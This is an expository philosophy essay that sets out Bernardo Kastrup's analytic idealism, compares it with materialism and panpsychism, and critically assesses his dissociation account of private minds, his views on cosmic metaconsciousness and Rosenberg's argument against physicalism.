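# Kastrup's Analytic Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem, Compared with Materialism and Panpsychism

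## The mind-body problem and the positions in dispute

The mind-body problem is the question of how conscious experience relates to the physical world, especially the brain. Bernardo Kastrup, a Dutch philosopher and computer scientist, answers it with analytic idealism, the view that only a single universal consciousness exists, that people and other living things are parts of it that have split off from the rest, and that matter is how its activity looks to those parts. His main rivals are materialists, who think that everything, including consciousness, is physical or fixed by physical facts, and panpsychists, who think that consciousness is a basic feature of matter.

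A sip of coffee raises the mind-body problem. Molecules bind to receptors on the tongue and in the nose, nerves carry signals to the brain, and neurons there fire in a pattern that a good enough instrument could record. The drinker also tastes something bitter. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the firing and the taste ordinarily go together, but they disagree about why. The firing might produce the taste, be the taste, run alongside it, or, as Kastrup proposes, be what the tasting looks like to an outside observer.

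Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for experience itself, meaning what it is like to taste coffee, see red or feel pain. In ordinary speech "consciousness" can also mean being awake or self-aware, but in this debate it nearly always means experience. Kastrup also distinguishes having an experience from knowing that one is having it, and calls the latter metaconsciousness. For example, someone deep in conversation may taste their coffee for several minutes before noticing that it has gone cold and sour.

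The hard problem of consciousness, a phrase that the philosopher David Chalmers made famous, is the problem of explaining why any physical process comes with experience. If neuroscientists could trace every step from a cup of coffee to the drinker's remark that it is too strong, they would have explained the remark, but it is not obvious that they would have explained why there was a taste. Kastrup argues in *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, an interview for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, that a complete list of the masses, charges, momenta and positions of an apple's particles would give no insight into how its sweetness tastes. Materialists have replies to this, and much of their disagreement with everyone else is about whether any of those replies works.

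### From materialism to idealism

In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers recalls a saying from his time as a graduate student that one starts as a materialist, becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and "ends up as an idealist". He does not know where it came from and allows that he may have hallucinated it. The order makes sense because each position responds to a difficulty in the one before it.

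Materialism owes its appeal to the success of the sciences. Physics, chemistry and biology have explained heat, digestion and heredity without positing anything nonphysical, and materialists expect science to explain the taste of coffee in the same way. The main difficulty for materialism is the hard problem of consciousness.

Dualists take that difficulty at face value and count matter and consciousness as two basic kinds of thing, as René Descartes did in the seventeenth century. But they have trouble explaining how consciousness could affect the body. The drinker seems to wince because the coffee tastes bitter. Yet as far as scientists can tell, every physical event has a physical cause, including the contraction of a facial muscle, which leaves the taste no part in causing the wince. Kastrup (2018) points out in *The Universe in Consciousness* that even Chalmers, who is more sympathetic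 to dualism than most, concedes that this is at least an initial case against it.

Panpsychists begin from Bertrand Russell's point that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. Physicists define charge by how charged things act on one another, and mass by its role in motion and gravity. Panpsychists propose that the intrinsic nature physics leaves out is consciousness. In the usual version, the smallest things, such as electrons, have extremely simple experiences, and these experiences cause the behavior that physicists describe from outside. This makes consciousness basic, as dualists wanted, and lets it have effects without disturbing physics, as materialists wanted. The chief difficulty is the combination problem of explaining how a vast number of tiny subjects could make up one coffee drinker with a single experience of taste.

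Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the one basic conscious thing. They don't need to explain how small subjects combine, and they can cite physics in support, since entangled quantum systems appear to be wholes that one cannot describe part by part. But they do need to explain how one universal subject could contain many private ones, so that what the drinker tastes stays hidden from the person across the table. This is called the decombination problem. Chalmers counts cosmopsychism as a kind of panpsychism, but because the two face opposite difficulties, it is clearer to use "panpsychism" only for the version with tiny subjects.

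Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental and that physical facts rest on mental facts. Panpsychists can allow an electron some properties that have nothing to do with experience, such as its position in space, and cosmopsychists can allow the same for the universe, but idealists allow no such properties at the basic level. Idealism is attractive partly because it has only one kind of basic thing, which everyone knows at first hand. Its chief difficulty is explaining why a wholly mental world should contain stones, distances and laws of nature that no one can change by wishing.

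Chalmers finds the same sequence in the recent history of his subject, where materialism rose in the 1950s and 1960s, dualists responded in the 1980s and 1990s, panpsychism flourished in the 2000s, and idealism has recently begun to revive. Korth, in *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, mentions a broader version by Vittorio Hösle, who proposed that philosophy moves in cycles that each end in some form of idealism. Coming last in such a sequence is not an argument for idealism. Chalmers himself has taken the first two steps and "flirted heavily" with panpsychism, but he ends his chapter by calling every position on the mind-body problem implausible, and he thinks idealism is not much worse off than the others.

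### Kinds of idealism

Chalmers defines idealism as the counterpart of materialism, with "mental" in place of "physical". The definition covers only concrete facts, so an idealist need not think that numbers exist in anyone's mind. It still includes views that have little else in common, and two of the distinctions Chalmers draws among them matter for classifying Kastrup's view.

One distinction is between anti-realist and realist idealism. For an anti-realist, the world is how things appear to observers. A cup's being on the table consists in its appearing there, consistently enough to rule out illusion. A realist idealist thinks that the world exists independently of us and is mental in its own nature, so the cup, or whatever underlies it, is still there when everyone has left the room. In Chalmers's more exact version, an anti-realist must hold that a physical fact's obtaining consists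 in its appearing to obtain, or something close to that. A realist can say that physical facts consist in a certain structure of causes and relations, and that experiences happen to be what has that structure.

Anti-realist idealists mostly start from worries about knowledge and distrust any claim that goes beyond appearances. Realist idealists tend to start from the question of how mind and matter fit together, and will accept claims that go far beyond appearances to answer it. Chalmers thinks the familiar objections to idealism are mostly objections to the anti-realist kind, and that philosophers have examined the realist kind much less closely.

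The second distinction concerns whose minds are basic. Micro-idealists say the basic minds are those of the smallest physical things, such as quarks and photons. Leibniz, who held that the world is made of mind-like units he called monads, comes close to this view, though Chalmers knows of no philosopher who is committed to exactly this position. Macro-idealists take the minds of human beings, and perhaps of other animals, as basic. Cosmic idealists recognise one basic mind, that of the universe as a whole or of a god. Chalmers sees a leaning towards this last view in Hegel and other nineteenth-century idealists, and in the Advaita Vedanta school of Hinduism and the Yogacara school of Buddhism.

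Chalmers does not rate the three forms of idealism equally. Macro-idealists commonly say that a rock on Mars that nobody has seen consists in the experiences people would have if they went there. Chalmers objects that this leaves too much unexplained. A table looks one way from the chair and another way from the door, and it will look much the same tomorrow. Most people explain this order by supposing that one table causes all the experiences. A macro-idealist who takes this view cannot, because the table consists of the possible experiences, and each truth about them has to be a separate basic fact.

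Micro-idealists have particular trouble explaining space. Particles are separated by distances, and it is hard to think of any relation between the experiences of two separate subjects that could be a distance. Such relations are easier to find within a single mind, for example between two patches of colour side by side in the visual field. This is one reason Chalmers considers cosmic idealism the most promising of the three forms of idealism, and about as promising as any version of panpsychism, provided that someone can solve its version of the decombination problem.

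George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose slogan was *esse est percipi* ("to be is to be perceived"), is the standard example of an anti-realist. On the other scale, he looks like a macro-idealist if we consider only human perceivers. But Berkeley also included God, whose perception can explain how a tree continues to exist when nobody is there to see it. With God included, both a cosmic mind and human minds are basic.

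Chalmers lists Kastrup as a cosmic idealist, citing *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017). In that paper, Kastrup holds that "spatially unbound consciousness" is the only basic thing. He takes individual minds, which are basic for Berkeley, to be parts of this one mind that are cut off from the rest.

Kastrup is a realist about the world and something close to a Berkeleyan about its physical properties. In the interview about his book, he affirms that something beyond individual minds would continue to exist if no one were looking, which is a realist claim. He also holds that this something has no definite shape, position or momentum until someone observes it, that each observer perceives a physical world of their own, and that Berkeley's slogan is right about matter. He accepts the label "objective idealism" for his view of the world and "subjective idealism" for his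 view of physicality. The view of physicality is anti-realist by Chalmers's test. An objection to one half of the theory may therefore not affect the other.

Korth objects to sorting idealists by size. He argues that traditional idealists wanted to make room for nonspatial things such as goodness and numbers, and that in their systems mind is at work on every scale at once. He grants that the grid is useful for the narrower purpose of comparing idealism with panpsychism as answers to the mind-body problem. His objection bears on Kastrup, who regards space and time as a framework that the perceiver's mind supplies. "Cosmic" in Kastrup's case therefore means that there is only one basic mind, not that this mind is as large as the universe.

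### Kastrup and his writings

Kastrup came to philosophy from engineering. He was born in Niterói, Brazil, in 1974, and in the mid-1990s he worked on the ATLAS experiment's data collection system at the European particle physics laboratory CERN. A side project with artificial neural networks led him to wonder how to build a conscious one. Each design he thought of handled data in a new way, but none gave him reason to expect that it would have experiences. Then he read a paper by Chalmers on the hard problem and concluded that his own unexamined materialism was at fault. He now has doctorates in computer engineering and philosophy and directs the Essentia Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes work on idealism. Closer to Truth's *Kastrup’s Analytic Idealism* credits him with drawing attention back to an idealism based on philosophical argument rather than religious tradition.

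*Why Materialism Is Baloney* (2014) was an early statement of Kastrup's position for general readers. The academic version followed in journals, chiefly in the 2017 paper that Chalmers cites and in *The Universe in Consciousness*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Kastrup (2018) then announced the book *The Idea of the World*, which joins ten of his papers into a single argument. Five papers also make up the core of his dissertation, *Analytic Idealism* (2019), which he defended at Radboud University in Nijmegen. *Analytic Idealism in a Nutshell* (2024) is a short summary. His latest book, *The Daimon and the Soul of the West* (2025), is about meaning and purpose in life. Iff Books publishes the books. Kastrup said in the interview that he also runs this imprint, though he takes no part in evaluating his own manuscripts. Anonymous reviewers read the papers in the dissertation.

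### The evidence in dispute

Much of the dispute is conceptual. It concerns whether facts about matter could entail facts about experience, whether small subjects could combine into a large one, and whether a large one could divide. Kastrup thinks psychiatry bears on the last question, because some patients with severe dissociation (a break in the normal integration of a person's mental contents) seem to have several separate centres of awareness at once. He uses case reports of such patients in his argument.

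Both sides also appeal to brain scans of people who have taken psychedelic drugs, and to studies of the effects of brain injury, oxygen loss and anaesthesia. They draw on physics experiments that test whether things have definite properties before anyone measures them, and on evolutionary models of whether the senses show the world as it is. Biology matters because the theories disagree about which things have minds of their own. Kastrup includes every living organism and excludes spoons and thermostats, whereas panpsychists attribute minds to things as small as particles.

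Other considerations don't depend on experiments. Every theory of mind and matter has to account for the orderly world that people share, which carries on regardless of what any of them wants. In his dissertation, Kastrup replies to thirteen objections, several of them based on everyday experience, such as the felt solidity of objects. Philosophers also compare the theories for simplicity, weighing how much each assumes against how much it explains. Materialists, panpsychists and idealists can often accept the same observation and describe it in their own terms, so some philosophers doubt that observation could ever decide between the theories.

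## What analytic idealism claims

Analytic idealism takes cosmic consciousness as the one fundamental thing and must explain everything else in terms of it. According to Kastrup, every living organism is an alter of cosmic consciousness, a dissociated part with its own point of view, surrounded by the thoughts of cosmic consciousness. He uses "thoughts" to mean all experiences other than perceptions, including feelings. A stone or a star is how some of these surrounding thoughts appear to an alter, and a cat or a neighbour is how another alter appears to it, which Kastrup calls their extrinsic appearance.

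In his dissertation, Kastrup uses "universe" to mean what people perceive and measure, not all that exists. He holds that the universe is in consciousness as ripples are in water. This differs from saying that the universe is conscious, which would suggest that it has an inner life in addition to a physical side. For Kastrup the physical side is itself experience, because it consists of what alters perceive.

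Kastrup lists five questions that anyone with this view has to answer. How do countless passing experiences arise in one lasting consciousness? How do private minds form inside it? Why does the perceived world feel so unlike thought, if only thought lies behind it? Why does brain activity track experience so closely, if it doesn't produce experience? And why do people share a world that none of them can change at will?

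### One consciousness, many experiences

Kastrup argues that an experience is nothing more than cosmic consciousness in a certain pattern of activity, which he calls an excitation, just as a dance is nothing more than the dancer moving. The taste of coffee and the sight of the cup are two patterns of activity in the same consciousness. Just as a dancer remains when a dance ends, cosmic consciousness can last while experiences come and go.

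Kastrup finds a precedent in quantum field theory, which treats each particle as an excitation of an underlying field. He proposes to keep the mathematics and replace the field with consciousness. He expects no loss of predictive power, which seems right because the equations stay the same, but for the same reason the change adds no new predictions. It also doesn't explain why one pattern of excitation tastes bitter and another looks red. Materialists face both that question and the hard problem of why there is experience at all, whereas Kastrup takes experience as given and only has to explain its variety.

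The word "excitation" suggests something like a vibrating guitar string, which needs space and time to move. If consciousness also needed space and time, it would not be the only basic thing. In the dissertation, Kastrup replies that space and time are themselves qualities of experience, and that talk of consciousness vibrating is only "penultimately true". He compares reality to a tightly crumpled letter that must be spread out to be read, which human thinking does by arranging things in space and time.

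The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that timeless experience is a contradiction in terms, since experience flows. Kastrup answers that people only ever encounter the past as a present memory and the future as a present expectation. That is true, but it concerns how people know about the past. Someone listening to a tune hears one note give way to the next, which is hard to describe without a before and an after. Kastrup's answer does not seem to me to overcome Schneider's objection, at least for experiences like this.

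### A small mind, cut in two

Analytic idealism holds that there is only one consciousness, so Kastrup must explain why people can't read each other's thoughts. He takes much of his starting point from the philosopher Itay Shani, who compares individual subjects to vortices in an ocean, each absorbed in its own concerns. Kastrup thinks absorption is too weak to explain the separation, because concentrating on one thing doesn't hide the others. While he looks at the letters he is typing, for example, he remains aware of the edges of his visual field. He instead appeals to the dissociation that psychiatrists describe, which he thinks can hide other experiences completely, because he takes the human mind as the best available sample of how cosmic consciousness works.

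In an undivided mind, one content evokes another, as when a feeling calls up an idea and the idea calls up a memory. Kastrup defines dissociation as the breaking of such links. In people it often follows trauma and affects memories of events, but he argues that it does not require an outside world, which cosmic consciousness lacked before there were alters. He imagines an infant who has lived from birth without any sensation. Its thoughts and feelings could still evoke one another, he argues, so the links between them could still fail.

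Kastrup draws this as a graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point is a mental content, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first content evokes the second. In an undivided mind, a chain of arrows leads from every point to every other. His diagrams leave the points unlabelled, but they could represent six contents of one person's mind.

| Content | Evokes | Can still reach after the cut |
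|---|---|---|
| A. The thought of coffee | B | B, C, D |
| B. A memory of a childhood kitchen | C | A, C, D |
| C. Homesickness | D | A, B, D |
| D. The idea of phoning a sister | A, E | A, B, C |
| E. Worry about the sister's health | F | F |
| F. A memory of a hospital corridor | E, A | E |

Thinking of coffee evokes the kitchen, the kitchen evokes homesickness, and homesickness evokes the idea of phoning the sister. That idea evokes coffee, because the two always talk over a cup, and also worry about her health. The worry and the hospital corridor evoke each other, and the corridor also evokes coffee because a coffee machine stood there. Through these eight one-way links, each of the six contents can lead to any of the other five, directly or through others, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs.

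Cutting the worry and the corridor off from the other four contents removes only two of the eight arrows, the one from D to E and the one from F to A. The first four contents can still reach one another, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes, and the last two can still reach each other, which makes 2 more, so 16 of the original 30 routes are gone. However long the person thinks about coffee, kitchens and phone calls, the worry never comes up, though all six contents are still there. If both groups are conscious at once, as Kastrup believes can happen in patients, then a second subject is still worrying, and its private field of experience consists of E and F.

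Privacy in both directions requires both arrows to fail. If only the arrow from D to E failed, the worry could still lead to the thought of coffee, but the thought of coffee could not lead to the worry. Kastrup mentions rare reports of one-way dissociation, in which one alter has some access to another's experiences but the other has none in return.

Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, calls the division "logical, not ontic", meaning that the contents lose their connections without becoming separate things. He compares them to database entries without an index, which no search will find but which are still part of the database. In the same way, an alter is still part of cosmic consciousness, and Kastrup adds that even its sense of being an "I" is that of cosmic consciousness.

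### Influence without association

An alter with no connection to its surroundings would have no world to perceive. Kastrup therefore adds another relation, which he calls impingement. Contents on one side of a dissociative boundary cannot evoke contents on the other, but they can influence them. He cites psychologists' reports that feelings a person has no access to can still change how that person thinks and acts. In the example, the hidden worry might sharpen the homesickness, and the person would feel worse without knowing why. Kastrup draws impingement as an overlap between points on either side of the boundary, with no arrow between them.

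An alter has to be open to influence but closed to evocation, so a lot depends on the difference between the two. Suppose the worry intensifies the homesickness, which in turn stirs up the worry. Counting these two influences as arrows restores all 30 routes. The graph is in two pieces only if influence does not count as a link.

Kastrup's remark that associations are logical suggests one way to tell them apart from influences. A memory inspires a thought because some implicit logic connects them, whereas an influence might be a push without any such logic. But many such pushes happen inside one mind, as when a headache spoils a mood, and influence between minds can be quite logical. If one person says "lemon", a listener thinks of a lemon. In the 2017 paper, Kastrup says only that contents cannot *directly* evoke one another across a boundary, so he could reply that the thought of the lemon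 arrives by way of a heard sound. On his account, though, the sound itself results from impingement, and the listener can learn a lot about its source from it.

Another way to draw the distinction looks better to me. When one content evokes another, the same subject has both, whereas when one content influences another across a boundary, a subject has the effect but not the cause. The person in the example feels the sharper homesickness but not the worry. This fits Kastrup's cases well, but it relies on the idea of one subject having both contents, which the missing arrows were meant to explain. If we have to know who has which experience before we can tell whether a link is an association, then associations can't settle who has which experience.

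The same difficulty arises even without considering influence. Someone may hear the fridge humming while tasting coffee. Perhaps the hum could lead to the thought of milk, and then to coffee, forming the chain that the graph requires. But the person has both experiences at once without going through that chain. Privacy concerns which experiences someone has together, and the graph records only which experiences can lead to others.

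So I think the graph depicts privacy and does not explain it. Kastrup himself claims fairly little for it, since he introduced it in the 2017 paper "for ease of visualization". His main argument is that dissociation divides human minds and might therefore divide a cosmic one. This is a fair way to argue, because people can reasonably believe that something happens before they know how, but it makes the theory depend heavily on the clinical reports. Kastrup doesn't offer a mechanism at the cosmic level either. In the dissertation he describes dissociation as a localised blockage in the activity of cosmic consciousness and treats it as one of the basic things cosmic consciousness can do. Because dissociation is supposed to explain life, nothing about living things can explain it. In *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, a conversation that the biologist Michael Levin published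 as a podcast, Kastrup adds that dissociation happened because it could, and that with enough time it was bound to.

### From influence to a perceived world

On Kastrup's account, there were thoughts but no perceptions until the first alter formed. Its boundary made perception possible, because thoughts outside the alter could then impinge on it. Thoughts are excitations, so those outside and those inside interfere where they meet, much as two sets of ripples form a further pattern where they cross. Perception is the alter's experience of this interference. The alter's own thoughts also impinge on the boundary from within, which is how a living thing acts on its surroundings. In the Mind Matters interview *If Nobody Looks at the Moon, Does It Exist?* (2021), Kastrup says that a world of objects in space and time therefore arises only when the mental states outside a person interact with that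 person's own.

Kastrup says that perceptions feel so unlike thoughts because they are thoughts in coded form. In his view, the sense organs are how an alter's boundary looks from outside, and evolution has shaped what they deliver. He draws on models by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argue that organisms survive better with a useful or compressed representation of their surroundings than with a faithful copy. Redness would then represent something in the surrounding thoughts without resembling it.

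This explains why a code would differ from what it stands for better than it explains why influence across a boundary would become colours and sounds at all. In most of Kastrup's human examples, hidden feelings alter someone's thinking, or hidden expectations distort a perception the person already has, but neither is experienced as tables and chairs. The closest case he offers is dreaming, in which, he says, dissociated drives appear as symbols. A dream does at least turn thoughts that the dreamer is unaware of thinking into a world the dreamer can see.

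Dreams also suggest a different version of the theory, which Kastrup considers in the dissertation and rejects. In this version, alters are like the branches of a shrub, which look separate but share a root. Dissociation doesn't reach the root, which dreams the world exactly as people see it and sends the dream to every branch. Appearances would then not encode or represent anything behind them. Kastrup objects that two televisions on the same channel can show the same film but cannot show each other, whereas people do see each other. He concludes that the view leads to solipsism, on which other people have no inner life.

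Kastrup's objection works if the dream travels in only one direction, but a defender of the shrub could let the branches send something back. Players in an online game see one another because a server collects what each of them does and includes it in everyone's picture. Kastrup's preferred version gives other minds a more natural place, since they are part of each alter's surroundings, but the television example doesn't rule out its rival.

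### Brains, bodies and a shared world

According to Kastrup, when a scientist scans the drinker's brain, the drinker's tasting is part of the mental environment that surrounds the scientist. The tasting affects that environment, which impinges on the scientist's boundary and causes the scientist to perceive a body with a brain in which neurons are firing. If the firing is only how the tasting looks from outside, we should expect the two to go together.

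Caffeine and blows to the head seem to show that matter can cause changes in mind. Kastrup replies that a drug or a blow is also the extrinsic appearance of mental activity outside the alter. That activity "pierces through" the alter's boundary and disrupts what goes on inside, just as a person's thoughts can disrupt their emotions. This makes idealism consistent with the correlation between brain and experience, but the correlation doesn't favour idealism, since materialists expect it too.

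The answer also commits Kastrup to experiences that correspond to the working of the liver and the big toe. The brain is made of the same living matter as the rest of the body, and he holds that all of an organism's metabolism is the appearance of its inner life. In his dissertation, Kastrup singles this out as an objection that poses legitimate difficulties. He replies that such experiences exist but the person cannot report them, either because the person has them without knowing it or because further dissociations within the alter separate them from the person. The reply is consistent but very hard to check, because a liver with experiences that nobody can report looks just like a liver with none.

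Kastrup's account implies that people share a world. Alters are like islands in one ocean, and the same thoughts impinge on all of them, so their perceptions agree. Nobody can change the laws of nature by wishing, because an alter's will is on its own side of the boundary.

### Experience without self-reflection

In Kastrup's view, cosmic consciousness has experiences but lacks metaconsciousness, the knowledge that it is having them. In his dissertation, he argues that to report an experience, even to oneself, a person needs a further experience of knowing the first, which need not accompany it. He gives the example of ordinary dreams, in which people have experiences without knowing that they are having them.

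Kastrup pictures metaconsciousness as a membrane that folds over on itself, so that a vibration in one part causes a matching vibration in the part lying on top of it. He leaves for later work the questions of how N differs in quality from X and whether N requires a sense of being a separate self.

In the 2017 paper, Kastrup hypothesizes only that the mind of the universe has raw experience. He does not propose that it has cognition, which he defines as the capacity to acquire knowledge or understanding. In the conversation that Levin published, he gives several reasons for denying that it has metaconsciousness. Amoebas look for food and avoid danger without any sign of self-reflection, so consciousness does not imply self-reflection. The ability to reflect evolved, either because it helped organisms survive or as a side effect of something that did, and it would be anthropomorphic to attribute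 an ability that apes acquired recently to nature as a whole. He adds that, as far as scientists know, metaconsciousness requires re-entrant loops, in which signals travel back and forth between parts of a system, and the universe is too big and expands too fast for light to complete such loops across it.

The amoeba example shows that something can be conscious without reflecting, but not that cosmic consciousness as a whole is unable to reflect. Richard Watson, who studies evolution, suggests in the conversation that small fragments of cosmic consciousness may be unable to do what larger fragments can. He also finds it strange to think that universal consciousness is dumber than people are. Kastrup denies having said so. He points to savants who can give the answers to enormous calculations but can't say how they got them. He thinks cosmic consciousness may have had tremendous intelligence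 of this spontaneous kind, which goes well beyond what he proposed in 2017.

Kastrup rejects the idea of a plan behind evolution, but he is open to evolution having an instinctive direction, as when a crocodile looks for the sun because it needs to warm up. He adds that analytic idealism does not require such a direction.

The argument from loops may conflict with Kastrup's claim that the universe is one mind. He notes in the same conversation that, according to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, any unified experience, reflective or not, requires re-entrant loops. If that is right and no loops span the universe, then the universe as a whole has no unified experience. Kastrup could reject this part of Tononi's theory and keep the narrower claim that *reportable* experience requires loops, but he would then need another explanation of what unifies cosmic consciousness.

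Many idealists have thought that the basic mind knows itself. The philosophy blog Critique of Pure Interest (2026) describes absolute idealists as identifying the basis of everything with a single self-aware mind. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte developed the idea that this mind brings itself into existence by being conscious of itself. On this view, self-consciousness could not be a late product of evolution, since without it there would have been nothing to evolve. The Indian philosopher and mystic Sri Aurobindo (1872–1950) also began from a richer mind than Kastrup does. Medhananda's *The Playful Self-Involution of Divine Consciousness* presents him as a cosmopsychist who held that the universal consciousness is divine.

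Grego (2025), a supporter of Kastrup, also makes this criticism in *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind*. He argues that Kastrup gets his own theory backwards when he makes metaconsciousness a product of evolution, because if the physical world is only an appearance, physical evolution cannot have produced anything mental. According to an editor's note to the essay, Kastrup replies that evolution is how certain mental processes look to alters, and that those processes produced individual minds. This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open whether the mind that divided was already self-aware. The fossil record may show roughly when self-aware alters appeared, but that is a separate question.

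Grego also asks why Kastrup relies on science here, when mystics and meditators claim to have met universal consciousness directly and often describe it as self-aware, compassionate and purposeful. One reply is that these people may be projecting their own self-awareness onto what they met. But Kastrup cites people's reports of an expanded sense of identity as evidence that the boundary around an alter can become porous, so he needs a reason to trust those reports while rejecting what people say about the consciousness they encountered.

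## The conceptual argument against materialism

Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a kettle could work out that the water was boiling, because boiling is nothing more than molecules behaving in a certain way. The hard problem of consciousness arises because it seems impossible to work out the taste of coffee in the same way, even from a complete account of the drinker's brain. The philosopher Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap.

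Kastrup illustrates the gap with spin, a property of particles that physicists label "up" or "down". One theorist could propose that spin up produces a feeling of cold and spin down a feeling of warmth. Another could propose the reverse, and nothing about spin would favour either proposal. Correlations between brain activity and people's reports might rule one out, but they would not explain why the other was true.

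The lack of a physical explanation of experience may only show how little anyone yet understands the brain. Kastrup therefore relies on an argument that no amount of neuroscience could provide one.

### What relations can imply

Gregg Rosenberg makes this argument in *The Argument against Physicalism*, a chapter of his book *A Place for Consciousness* (2004). It has five steps once the conclusion about materialism is added.

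1. Physicists describe things only by how they differ from one another and how they affect one another.
2. No description of this kind, however complete, implies what an experience is like.
3. So the physical facts do not imply the facts about experience.
4. If materialism were true, the physical facts would imply all the other facts.
5. So materialism is false.

Rosenberg defends the claim about physics with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. A cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. These rules specify only that being on differs from being off and follows a certain pattern, not what being on is. Rosenberg calls this a bare difference. He then asks the reader to imagine a world in which these rules are all of physics.

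In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five cells that moves across the grid, and anyone who knows this and the game's rules can check that the rules produce one. John Conway, who invented the game, proved that it allows patterns that copy themselves. Rosenberg accepts that it might even contain organisms, ecologies and economies, because these all depend on what their parts do. But he argues that the rules could never imply a taste or a colour, because each is more than a pattern of differences. He thinks the same is true of real physics. Physicists distinguish charge from mass and spin and state the laws each obeys, which is the same kind of information about more complicated things.

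The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland object that arguments like this exploit people's inability to imagine how neurons could explain experience. Rosenberg replies that he reasons from what kind of fact the rules can imply, not from what people can imagine. That answers the objection for gliders and economies, but his claim that a taste is more than a pattern still comes from attending to tastes.

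Rosenberg argues that people can observe their experiences. His only evidence that he was thinking about his childhood one night was the images and remembered sounds that went through his mind. If he knows what he was thinking about, he must have been aware of them. But being aware of something doesn't reveal everything about it. People saw lightning for thousands of years without knowing it was an electrical discharge. Rosenberg allows that experienced qualities may have hidden natures, and a materialist can suggest that the hidden nature of a taste is a pattern of differences.

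The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the Game of Life is a computer program and that a simulated laser contains no electrons. This misses Rosenberg's point, because he is imagining a world with those rules, not a simulation of ours. The reviewer's other objection is more serious. Some materialists hold that the redness in an experience of a rose is the way the rose's surface reflects light. Reflectance is a measurable physical property, so on this view the physical world already contains the quality that the Game of Life lacks.

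But reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface sends back at each wavelength, is itself a relation between the surface and the light. A person in a dark room can also dream of a red rose. The reviewer could say that the dreaming brain represents a reflectance that nothing in the room has, but would still need to explain why representing a reflectance feels like anything.

### The coloured dots

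Kastrup illustrates the point with an example from Rosenberg. A field of tightly packed red and yellow dots looks orange from far enough away. If we replace the red and yellow with another pair of colours that have the same difference in wavelength, such as yellow and green, the pattern of differences stays the same but the field no longer looks orange. Kastrup concludes that one pattern of differences can yield two different experiences, so patterns of difference do not entail experiences.

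A numerical example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the yellow light has a wavelength of 580 nanometres, the red 650 and the green 510, so that the yellow is 70 nanometres from each of the others. People with normal colour vision have three types of colour receptor in the eye. Light at 650 nanometres excites the long-wavelength receptors much more than the medium-wavelength ones, whereas light at 510 excites the medium-wavelength receptors more. The eye therefore sends different signals to the brain for the red and green fields.

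The fields share the 70-nanometre gap and the arrangement of the dots, but a materialist need not think that these alone determine the colour. The physical facts also include the wavelengths themselves and how the eye responds to them. A materialist who considers all these facts would expect the fields to look different, and can deny that the two cases have the same physical structure.

Rosenberg's own version uses pairs of colours whose hues are equally far apart in experience, with no mention of wavelength, and he calls the result only "suggestive". It does show that the distance between two hues doesn't determine which hue lies between them. But someone who thinks structure determines quality can appeal to all the relations among colours instead of one distance. Psychologists map these relations by asking people how similar colours look. According to *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and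 the Role of Computational Context* (2024), the resulting map is an asymmetric cone. Orange and yellow-green relate differently to the other colours in such a space, so the full set of relations might identify orange even though a single distance can't.

Picking out orange is easier than explaining why anyone experiences it. An engineer could build a sorting machine whose internal states had the same similarity relations as human colours, but that would not settle whether the machine saw anything. Rosenberg accepts that colours have a structure but thinks they are contents occupying places in it.

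*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) challenges Kastrup more directly by claiming that all quality is structure. Its example is the experience of reading a sentence, in which the words lie side by side on the page. It lists the relations that make up this spatial experience, then looks for causal relations within a physical system that could mirror them. The approach is plausible for space, since being spread out may well be a matter of how places relate to one another, but bitterness looks harder to explain this way. The method also works back from the experience to the causal relations, so someone who started with only those relations would still need a reason to believe that an experience came with them.

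The dots therefore add little to Rosenberg's case, which depends on whether a taste could turn out to be a very rich set of relations. He has no example in which the experience changes while all the relations stay the same.

### Matter as a model

Kastrup argues separately, in *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation*, that nobody has ever observed matter outside consciousness. People have perceptions, such as the sight and feel of a cup. They suppose that a material world lies behind these perceptions to explain why they are orderly, shared and independent of anyone's wishes. They then attribute properties to that world that nobody perceives, such as mass, to explain how it behaves. A person feels the weight of the cup but not its mass. Kastrup thinks that people can be less confident with each step away from perception.

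Kastrup concludes that mind and matter are not alternatives on the same level. He defines a dichotomy as a pair for which one test settles both sides. A doctor who finds that a patient is alive, for example, needs no further test to know that the patient isn't dead. Mind and matter don't fit this definition, because introspection can reveal a feeling but not an electric charge. For Kastrup, matter is part of a model that people construct in mind. In his view, materialists face the hard problem because they are trying to derive mind from something mind made up. He sees no equal difficulty in deriving matter from mind.

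Shani, whose picture of subjects as vortices Kastrup adapted, objects in a commentary printed with the paper that the *concept* of matter depends on minds but matter itself, if it exists, need not. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell made the same point against Berkeley. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed before anyone identified it through a telescope, but the planet's existence did not depend on their inference. Kastrup might reply that they later saw Neptune, whereas nobody could perceive matter outside perception. That makes the existence of matter harder to check, but it doesn't make it less likely.

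In his response, Kastrup entirely agrees with Shani's distinction between the concept of matter and matter itself. He says his argument concerns "epistemic cost", meaning how much confidence each theory allows, and is not a direct argument about what exists. This is a large concession. The paper calls the hard problem "fundamentally insoluble" because materialists try to reduce mind to one of its own abstractions. If matter may be more than an abstraction, then deriving mind from matter may be difficult, but it is not a paradox. Shani also points out that Descartes believed in both mind and matter, although he thought we know our minds better.

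The argument from parsimony also has a gap. Another commentator, Chris Fields, grants that momentary experiences such as a pain are given, but argues that people infer the existence of a lasting mind that holds them together. Kastrup answers that experiences are no more distinct from mind than a dance is from the dancer. This might establish that something is having the present experience, but not that it lasts or is the same in everyone.

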